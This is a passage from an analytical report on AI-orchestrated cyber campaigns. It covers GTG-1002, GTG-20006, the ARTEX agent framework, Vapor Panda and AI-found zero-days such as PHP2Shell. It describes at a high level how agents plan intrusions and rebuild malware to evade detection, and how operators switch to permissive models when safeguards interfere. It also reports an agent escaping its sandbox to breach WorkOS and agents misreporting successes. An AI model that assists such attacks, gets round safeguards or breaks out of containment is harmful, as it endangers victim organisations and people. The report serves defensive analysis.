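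Many security researchers objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. Its report contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish these so that other organisations can search their networks for the same intruders. A security researcher who writes as djnn also complained that the report did not identify the hackers' tools or explain what information they had taken. Kevin Beaumont, a security expert, criticised the missing indicators too, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

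The omission is a little easier to understand because the hackers used common tools, and the fingerprint of a public scanning program would also turn up on the machines of many legitimate security testers. But the addresses of the hackers' servers could still have helped, and a victim who had not heard from Anthropic had no way to search for them.

Other critics suspected a commercial or political motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such announcements, but LeCun had a commercial interest too, because Meta had released open-weight models. The report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, since a foreign spy group had used its product to break into companies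 and government agencies.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", as TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported. The hundreds of accounts that Anthropic later studied weaken this objection, because many other people had got Claude to help with malicious work, though GTG-1002 was unusual in how it combined the pieces of that work.

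Graham's testimony answered some of the criticism. He said Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI companies. The public cannot examine these indicators. He also acknowledged that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity.

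Most of the later evidence still comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues added that GTG-1002 had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets, but did not say what kind of infrastructure or how deep the hackers got. MITRE lists the case in its public catalogue as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry relies on published accounts, so it adds no independent confirmation. It describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution to the Chinese state.

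American politicians took the case seriously, but not all of them adopted Anthropic's language. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous". This is probably the fairest description, because Claude could work for long stretches without help but people still decided whether each attack should continue.

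### GTG-20006 and its Ukrainian targets

Outsiders have much better evidence for GTG-20006. On 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic published its own account, Microsoft (2026) described a hacking campaign that redirected people who connected to hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft published internet addresses, file fingerprints and a long analysis of the malware, and its analysts saw the hackers use AI to support "a significant portion" of these operations. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped with Microsoft's investigation, but Microsoft also observed the attacks itself.

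Microsoft thinks the hackers belong to Midnight Blizzard, a long-running espionage group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links them to the group. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

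Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" this many government and defense organisations, which overstates the finding because Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the hackers' plans or reconnaissance.

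Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats were the most common targets, followed by companies that make military drones or their parts. The hackers copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what product the company planned to release next. This information could help Russia in the war even if the hackers never damaged any machines.

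The hackers reached some people indirectly by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They routed guests' traffic through servers they controlled and used fake update messages to try to get guests to install malware. They combined hotel records with stolen personal data to find people connected to Ukraine.

AI agents helped at every stage, researching targets, setting up phishing websites, running some commands inside victims' networks and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. As with GTG-1002, the methods were mostly familiar. Microsoft noted that the group had been using one of its main phishing techniques since 2024, and that combining it with hotel Wi-Fi might simply make it more convincing.

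### Malware that agents repair after detection

Antivirus programs recognise malware partly through signatures, which are patterns that match files analysts have already studied. A new signature can make an expensive hacking tool useless until its developers change it. GTG-20006 had some agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, other agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The new version then went onto a server for use in later attacks.

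People mainly intervened to improve the written instructions that guided these workflows. They did not have to redesign the malware themselves each time.

This job suits an AI agent because a security product either detects the file or does not, so each attempt has a fairly clear result. An agent can make many bad guesses and still succeed eventually, because the test rules out the failures without a person having to read them. Invented findings, which were a serious nuisance for GTG-1002, would do much less harm here.

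The loop can also shift work from attackers to defenders. Suppose a security company needs one day to create and distribute a signature, and a skilled programmer needs five days to rebuild the malware, so each signature makes more work for the attackers than for the company. If agents can rebuild the malware in an hour, the attackers may have a working version before the company has finished distributing its signature, and the company's analysts must start over. These numbers are invented, but attackers would keep the advantage as long as rebuilding the malware was quicker and cheaper than detecting the new version.

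Anthropic wrote that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but qualified its claim that capable attackers could outpace detection with "at least in theory". Anthropic did not report how often the agents succeeded or how long the rebuilt malware remained undetected. Its account gives good reason to think the method can work, but without those figures it can't be used to measure how much defenders have lost.

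Defenders also have methods that do not depend on recognising a particular file. Malware still has to collect information and send it somewhere, which can be harder to disguise than the file. Microsoft recommended blocking a rarely needed sign-in method that the hackers abused, using passkeys instead of passwords, and avoiding hotel Wi-Fi where possible. Rebuilding the malware would not defeat these measures. However, they cost money and are less convenient, and not every organisation will adopt them.

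Some of the malware in this campaign also stopped infected computers from receiving security updates, so a new signature might never reach them.

### What stayed human

Human operators controlled different parts of the two campaigns. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps of each attack, including the first use of an exploit and the final choice of data to take. GTG-20006's operators chose individual targets and directed the intrusions, but scheduled jobs then renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without anyone approving each round.

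Anthropic presents GTG-20006 as an example of AI becoming more autonomous, but later places the group in the middle of the range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the operation. An agent may need permission to enter a new network but not to collect mail from an account the hackers already control.

Human approval is not a permanent requirement of the technology. Graham said in 2025 that GTG-1002 still needed people at several decision points, and unreliable results gave its operators a good reason to keep people involved. By 2026, Anthropic had found criminals running tools that looked for flaws in live websites and exploited them without human approval. A state might still prefer to approve such steps because a clumsy intrusion can expose a valuable operation or cause a diplomatic crisis, but another government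 could choose to accept those risks.

Several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's 2026 report came from operations in which people directed every step, so greater autonomy does not necessarily mean greater harm. GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. Agents can make such thefts quicker and cheaper, but the damage depends largely on what data the victim holds and what the hackers do with it.

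### Why both campaigns remained contained

GTG-1002 chose about 30 targets, broke into a handful and stole information. Anthropic did not report that any victim stopped operating or that the intrusion spread by itself to other organisations. The victims could not make the stolen information secret again, but they could close the attackers' hidden accounts and change the stolen passwords if they knew about them.

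This last condition matters because Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not remove those teams from a victim's network. They could keep spying with ordinary tools or save the access for later sabotage, although there is no public evidence that they planned any.

GTG-20006 is a less clear-cut case. The hotel attacks exposed the devices of guests who had no connection to Ukraine, and Microsoft found compromised Wi-Fi networks in several countries. These networks had similar equipment and management systems, which suggested that the hackers might have broken into services shared by many venues. The identity records also belonged to people who had done nothing to attract Russian intelligence's attention.

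The campaign still counts as contained because its known harm was theft through organisations the hackers chose to compromise, with no reported breakdown of services that others relied on. As in the SolarWinds case, though, the hackers could have used the same access to cause more disruption.

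## How one operator attacks hundreds of organisations at once

GTG-1002's hackers built their own agent framework before attacking about 30 organisations. By the summer of 2026 anyone could download a similar framework. On 26 July a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). An operator gives ARTEX a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack.

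By November, Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940 have ties to China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet to North Korea. Storm-3358 operates from Cambodia and is financially motivated, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

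### How ARTEX divides the work

Autumn-27 said ARTEX was only for authorised penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its network to find weaknesses. ARTEX contains no AI model. The operator connects one, and ARTEX supplies the hacking tools and organises the work.

@IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026) summarises Microsoft's account of ARTEX's design, which is the fullest. The operator defines the targets, and a model splits the job into goals that the software can verify. A planner agent reads a shared record of everything found so far and issues a short instruction. A worker agent carries it out with ordinary hacking tools and adds the result to the record. The planner issues another instruction after each new entry, until the agents reach the goal or a preset limit. A reporter agent then writes up the weaknesses and how to reproduce them.

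Suppose one worker finds a forgotten login page and another finds an old password in a public file. Neither is much use alone, but both go into the shared record, so the planner can connect them and send a third worker to try the password on the page. The shared record also lets many workers attack one target without repeating each other's work.

Operators can run ARTEX with almost any model, including open-weight models and versions modified to remove safeguards. If an account runs out of credit, ARTEX can switch to another provider. Microsoft warned that, as a result, no single provider can restrict ARTEX or see everything it does. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally left their databases open to the internet. These installations most commonly used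 Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, after attacks on South Korean banks, but other users had already copied it more than 12,000 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reported that the security company Infrawatch later found over 130 variants. In November ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks. Attackers can also use several open-source alternatives, including PentAGI, HexStrike, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI.

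Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX for attacks. Check Point found 1,608 live control panels on the public internet. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, found 1,465, but about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). That leaves roughly 815 installations that look distinct. Some presumably belong to legitimate testers, and the scans miss any behind a firewall.

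### Vapor Panda: nine victims or 140

On 17 October 2026, a group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using ARTEX. Over 11 days the group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and 19 American organisations in industries such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

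CrowdStrike has given two very different figures for how many of the attacks succeeded. In its report, it confirmed that the hackers had done something inside nine organisations after breaking in, such as installing a backdoor. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, a figure that includes both confirmed break-ins and ones in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate is below 5% by the first figure and about 70% by the second.

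Both figures can be right, because a hacker may break into a machine and never return to it. The higher figure, 140, may be too high if it relies on the transcripts of the operation that CrowdStrike recovered, because agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

A person still directed the agents. The transcripts show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points, including one to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. The operator also supplied material that the agents could not have found on their own. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* describes an attack on a Greek government body in which the operator gave an agent a 2022 file containing the mail server's authentication keys. Nobody seems to have changed the keys since, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. From there it got into the internal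 network using another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

Chinese intelligence services have been stealing files for years and probably have many such leftovers. Most would turn out to be useless, and trying them all by hand would be tedious. AI agents can do it with little human effort, so an old theft that seemed harmless can become dangerous.

CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, and the group's targets widened at the same time to include pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence organisations. The agents may have made it practical to attack a wider range of targets, or the group may have received new orders.

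### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Storm-0940 found a way to reach many organisations through one supplier. ConnectWise sells software for managing IT systems, and its Cloud Backup service has standing permission to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. The hackers obtained some of the service's credentials and used ARTEX to try to enter the environments of more than 2,250 customers.

Accounts differ on how many organisations the hackers entered. Microsoft wrote that the group had used ARTEX to "attempt to sign-in" to these organisations' systems and that most of its targeting had failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the alert described a compromise that "gave access" to all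 2,250. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) mentioned only attempted access, and reported that the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised customers. The stolen credentials therefore gave the hackers a possible route into more than 2,250 organisations, of which they are known to have entered at least 162, or about 7%.

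Microsoft cautioned that a successful login does not prove that the group took customer data. But it also said the group had gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Some reports confuse this attack with the ConnectWise compromise, in which the hackers used stolen credentials to enter customers' networks.

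ConnectWise took several cloud services offline after the attack and was still restoring Cloud Backup on 25 October, nine days after it first warned customers. Shared suppliers are an important way for harm to spread. In this case, customers lost a service even if the hackers never entered their accounts.

### The breaches at US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with ARTEX. The hackers reportedly got into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, a Reuters account in The Straits Times. The FBI and CISA declined to comment, so the attribution rests on what officials told the newspaper. In its November alert, which covered ARTEX more generally, the FBI said attackers had used the tool since at least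 August against organisations in many sectors, including government.

The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes and cracks down on hacking, and objected to the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China".

It is not yet clear how serious the breaches were. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* noted that they might resemble the opportunistic probing of earlier years. But experts and officials found it unusual for so many attacks to succeed in different places at once, and thought AI was helping the hackers get in. ARTEX would produce that pattern, but so would a newly discovered flaw in software that all the agencies use.

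TechRadar's earlier report, *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*, said that unidentified attackers, apparently using ARTEX, had stolen data from the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies. An attack with ARTEX also forced the European Commission to shut down two staff applications, one for human resources and one for medical expenses. Even hackers who only want to steal information can thus interrupt a service, because the victim may have to switch it off to remove them.

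### How many targets one person can supervise

The number of skilled hackers a group had used to limit how many organisations it could attack at once, but with AI agents the limit depends on how much human attention each target needs.

Suppose an agent works on a target for two hours and then needs six minutes of a person's time. Two hours contain 20 six-minute periods, so one person can keep about 20 targets going by moving from one to the next. An eight-hour shift fits about four rounds. If four rounds are enough to finish a target, one person can get through 20 targets a day, or 220 in 11 days.

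That is close to Vapor Panda's total, but the match does not prove that one person ran the campaign. Several people can share a controller, and CrowdStrike has not published how long each target took. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), CrowdStrike did judge that ARTEX probably lets a single operator attack more targets at once than they could manually.

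Six minutes per review is realistic, since GTG-1002's operators spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude hours. But the number of targets one person can supervise depends heavily on review time. It falls to four if the agents invent so many findings that each review takes half an hour, and rises to 120 if a review takes one minute. More reliable models could therefore greatly increase the scale of attacks even if they were no better at breaking into any one network.

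Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the company had seen more than 1,500 with ARTEX, about 37 times as many. If those 1,500 commands were spread over 20 targets, each target would receive 75 an hour, nearly twice what a person typically manages against one.

But the number of commands is a poor measure of results, because ARTEX's agents often try many variations of something that fails, and each one counts. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports a comparison that is closer to results, from Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one investigation, attackers with an agent framework exploited 50 flaws and attack paths inside an organisation in ten hours, which Rubin thought would have taken people a couple of weeks. If a couple of weeks means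 80 working hours, the agents were eight times as fast. This is one company's estimate from one case, but eight is probably a better guide to the real uplift than 37.

Much of the delay in an intrusion comes from people. The security company Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking hackers who attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America with CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, it secured its access in two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it moved between machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour.

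The cost of running AI models is unlikely to hold a state back. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $140. Other attackers avoid paying by using stolen accounts. Amazon's security researchers found a campaign that used stolen AI accounts to search for more accounts to steal.

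Criminals have reached a similar scale without a government behind them. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group mostly used ARTEX and took about 8.2 million records. The FBI warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could now run complex attacks on many targets at once. This gives states a wider choice of people who could work for them, whether contractors or criminals they tolerate.

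### What happens when nobody reviews the work

Some operators have almost entirely stopped supervising their agents. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point studied, the agents pursued 292 objectives and produced 400,791 messages, and nobody gave them any instructions after setting the initial goals. At five seconds a message, a person would need more than 550 hours to read them all.

The campaign made no money. The agents found serious flaws, but they sometimes wrongly treated a normal reply from a web service as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency.

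A thief soon discovers this kind of mistake because the money never arrives, but a spy agency could collect worthless documents for months without noticing. States therefore have a stronger reason than criminals to keep human reviewers.

Agents can also attack organisations that their operators did not choose. A researcher was using ARTEX to test models' hacking abilities when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides services to software developers. It copied customer data, which the researcher later deleted. This accident had a single victim, but a state's agents could make the same mistake while working on hundreds of targets, and the operation could then spread beyond the organisations the attackers chose.

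### Old weaknesses and a lot of noise

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. ARTEX's agents guess weak passwords, look for credentials left in public code and exploit flaws that the victim could have patched. Google's researchers called the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. Installing patches quickly and changing passwords and keys after a leak would block many of these attacks.

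ARTEX is also easy to notice. By default it does nothing to hide its activity, and its agents send bursts of varied requests, retry immediately and move between stages of an attack faster than a person could. Britain's NCSC wrote on 24 November that agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed". These frameworks interact with almost everything they find, so decoys work well against them. A fake server or password has no legitimate users, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. According to @IT, Microsoft found that decoys detected the agents accurately and reduced the attack traffic, and that false evidence of success could make an agent stop.

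However, defenders must notice an attack in time to respond. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to stealing secrets from a victim's cloud storage in five minutes. In another, attackers took 15 minutes to get from one compromised account to deep access. These are probably among the fastest cases, since companies tend to publicise the striking ones. But a security team that takes half an hour to answer an alarm would have been too late in both. Even when nobody had told an agent to be careful, WorkOS was slow to notice it.

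The noise does little harm to a quick theft, because the hackers already have the documents by the time the victim finds out. It matters more for pre-positioning, where a group like Volt Typhoon needs its access to stay hidden for years. CrowdStrike published its findings on Vapor Panda 12 days after the campaign began. A state could still use agents to find ways in and then have people quietly maintain the most valuable access.

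The NCSC and Google both expect the tools to become stealthier, and some of the noise comes from settings an operator can change, such as how fast the agents work. If an attack took 20 hours instead of two and still needed only six minutes of human review, one person could supervise 200 targets at once instead of 20. The campaign would need no more human labour, and a patient government could easily accept the delay, so defenders should not count on these attacks remaining noisy.

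### Google's forecast of full autonomy

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google Threat Intelligence Group forecast on 16 November 2026 that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, that is, between mid-February and mid-May 2027.

Rohit Nambiar, from the same Google team, was among the more sceptical. Before the forecast appeared, he said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that he also called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. He was describing the present, so his remarks do not contradict the forecast, but they show how much would have to change in a few months for it to come true.

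Much depends on what counts as "sophisticated". The cryptocurrency campaign, the clearest example of full autonomy so far, ran without human help once it had its goals, but it failed. In another case, Unit 42 found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used DeepSeek to choose targets and launch attacks without human intervention, but the hacker had exploited the flaws by hand in the attacks with confirmed effects. The best-documented successes so far have therefore involved a person at some stage.

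The forecast may be hard to check. Investigators usually see what happens on the victim's network, where a command from an agent looks much the same whether or not a person approved it. Check Point could tell how little the operators had intervened only because they had left their databases open. A competent intelligence service is less likely to do that, so the first successful state attack carried out without human help could go unrecognised for some time.

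Google's timetable seems plausible for ordinary targets. The agents can already do most of the separate steps, and the checks that hackers are adding to their frameworks should remove many false successes. Well-defended networks may take longer, particularly where an agent has to stay hidden or judge what is worth stealing. If human review becomes unnecessary, the number of operators will no longer limit a campaign's size, and the main limit will be how many organisations have weaknesses the agents can find and use.

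## How AI changes the finding and use of software flaws

The agents in these campaigns mostly used stolen passwords and flaws that the victims could have patched. New exploits would also let them into organisations that install patches promptly and protect their passwords, but attackers have never had many such exploits. Google counted 100 zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch is available) in use worldwide in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

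### Why working exploits were scarce

Building a zero-day exploit requires finding a mistake that the software's developers missed, working out whether an outsider can reach it, and writing code that uses it without crashing the target. This can take a specialist months. The exploit may stop working soon after its first use, because a victim who notices the attack can report the flaw and the developer can fix it. Governments therefore had good reason to save their best exploits for important targets.

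Anthropic described working exploits and the skilled people who use them as the two things that have historically limited cyber operations. Frameworks such as ARTEX reduce the need for skilled people. Models can also increase the supply of exploits, partly by finding unknown flaws. Older tools look for flaws by feeding a program strange input until it crashes, or by searching its code for patterns known to be dangerous. Neither method works well when the code runs as written but the programmer trusted something they shouldn't have. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks models are good at finding such mistakes because they can infer what the programmer intended and identify where the code contradicts it.

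Models can also turn a published patch into an attack. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the flaw was. Hackers did this by hand long before AI. An exploit is much more useful to an attacker if it is ready before most owners have installed the patch.

### GTG-10007's search for flaws

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used Claude to look for software flaws around the clock. It told its agents to provide evidence for their findings. The agents converted the software that runs on network appliances into a more readable form and searched it for possible mistakes. They then wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product in the group's own lab, revising and retesting those that failed. Exploits that worked went into a private collection.

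One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic did not report how many were real, but if only a quarter were, a small group would have found at least three in a month, while attackers worldwide used about eight a month in 2025. The group's main project was searching for flaws in a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. The search found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its lab.

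The group also targeted about 50 real organisations. It tried to exploit several governments' appliances, which were of the same kinds that its agents had studied.

It is unclear whether GTG-10007 worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic called its activity espionage and said it collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but did not say that any government directed it. The operators probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic also wrote that the group's hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China, although it separately reported that the group had obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Either a contractor or ambitious students hoping to become contractors might behave this way.

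### The zero-day that criminals built with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, but it still required a valid password. The programmer had written in an exception that contradicted the rule requiring the second check, and Google thinks models are good at finding this kind of flaw.

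Google had high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The exploit contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which a human criminal would have little reason to include. This is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

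Google told the software's developer, and this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google has not published a comparable case from a state-backed group, but several such groups are working on it. UNC2814, a group linked to China, used Gemini to look for flaws in TP-Link's router software. Other hackers experimented with an add-on that gives a model more than 85,000 past flaws to learn from. Chinese spies may also have stolen source code from technology companies in a 2025 campaign, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that such code could help them find new zero-days. A model with the source code can skip the slow conversion that GTG-10007's agents had to do.

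### From patch to attack without a person

In November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, a system that used several AI models to turn software patches into attacks without human involvement. Google's analysts found it on a server that the operator had left exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). When developers announced a patch for a popular web application, the system compared the code before and after the patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it.

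A file on the server contained comments in Russian, one of which described exploit_agent as a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not link the operator to a government. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the published account does not establish that exploit_agent's exploits obtained it. The case is therefore better evidence of automation than of successful attacks.

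Google's analysts also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. August may have been an outlier. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported an average of 11 a month from January to August, which implies about nine a month from January to July. The count covers all zero-day exploits, whether or not AI helped make them.

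### How much a faster exploit gains

If the share of unpatched systems halves every 20 days, it is 0.5^(t/20) after t days. An exploit ready on day 30 can reach 0.5^1.5, or 35%, of systems, while one ready on day 1 can reach 0.5^0.05, or 97%. If a million organisations use the software, the faster exploit can reach about 970,000 of them and the slower one about 350,000.

This assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch, which is rarely true. The last column of the table assumes that 40% never do and that the unpatched share of the rest halves every 20 days.

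| Day the exploit is ready | Unpatched if everyone eventually patches | Unpatched if 40% never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 90% | 94% |
| 30 | 35% | 61% |
| 80 | 6% | 44% |
| 120 | 2% | 41% |

Developing an exploit faster matters most when it used to take weeks. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future said the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). In the example, that drop raises the share of exposed systems only from 90% to 97%, because few people have patched by the third day.

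The security company VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in the company's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). In the example, that change quadruples the exposed share if everyone eventually patches, but hardly affects it if 40% never do. Faster exploits therefore matter more to organisations that patch within a few weeks than to those that never patch, which even a slow attacker could already enter.

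### PHP2Shell

The most serious scare over AI-found flaws came in October 2026 and involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz had found them in August with help from an OpenAI project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). Together the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a web server without a password.

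The PHP Foundation planned to publish patches on 21 October, but word got out a day early. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, according to Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The University of Vienna and several public bodies in France and elsewhere took their websites offline until they could patch. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. It is not known how the attacker learned of the flaws.

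Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw attempts to exploit the flaws rise from thousands to millions. Many were harmless, since about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws was labelled as defensive. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a decoy server, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the feared mass attacks had not yet happened.

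That day, the security company Dream reported the first confirmed breaches of real systems. It said Chinese hackers had combined PHP2Shell with an older Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The firewalls were vulnerable because their management pages run on PHP. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). Unit 42 verified the hackers' tools and results. Dream found signs that the hackers used AI, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The hackers' goal was also unclear, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), so the case does not show that a state was responsible.

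Kaspersky reported on 3 November that there was still no confirmed large-scale compromise, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). The hackers had found about 19,000 devices but selected only 240 as targets. An exploit for PHP2Shell must match exactly how a server arranges its memory, which varies with the version of PHP, its settings and the application that uses it. The hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared online after the patches did not work.

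Some security professionals now think the response was excessive, though this was still disputed on 3 December, when Irei (2026) discussed it in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The precautions look reasonable given what people knew on 20 October. The flaws may also have caused harm that had not yet been discovered. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that real compromises usually come to light weeks or months later.

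Contagion usually spreads through a single exploit that works everywhere, but the variety among PHP servers prevented this. AI could weaken that protection by letting attackers automatically adapt an exploit to each server, so they would not need one that works on all of them. Hacktron tested how long models took to adapt a working PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. The most advanced models needed hours. The open-weight models failed, but Hacktron expects them to catch up.

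Many servers would still be vulnerable to such an attacker. Nearly a week after the patches came out, 32.5 million of the PHP services that reveal their version ran a vulnerable one and 11.2 million ran a fixed one, so 74% of them were unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By early November the unpatched share was about 63%, close to what the 20-day example predicts. But administrators did much of the patching in the first two days and then slowed sharply, so the second assumption, in which many never patch, is probably more realistic.

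Outdated software is a large part of the problem. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Its team had known about the underlying bug for two years but had not realised how dangerous it was.

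### Twice as many flaws, and how many get exploited

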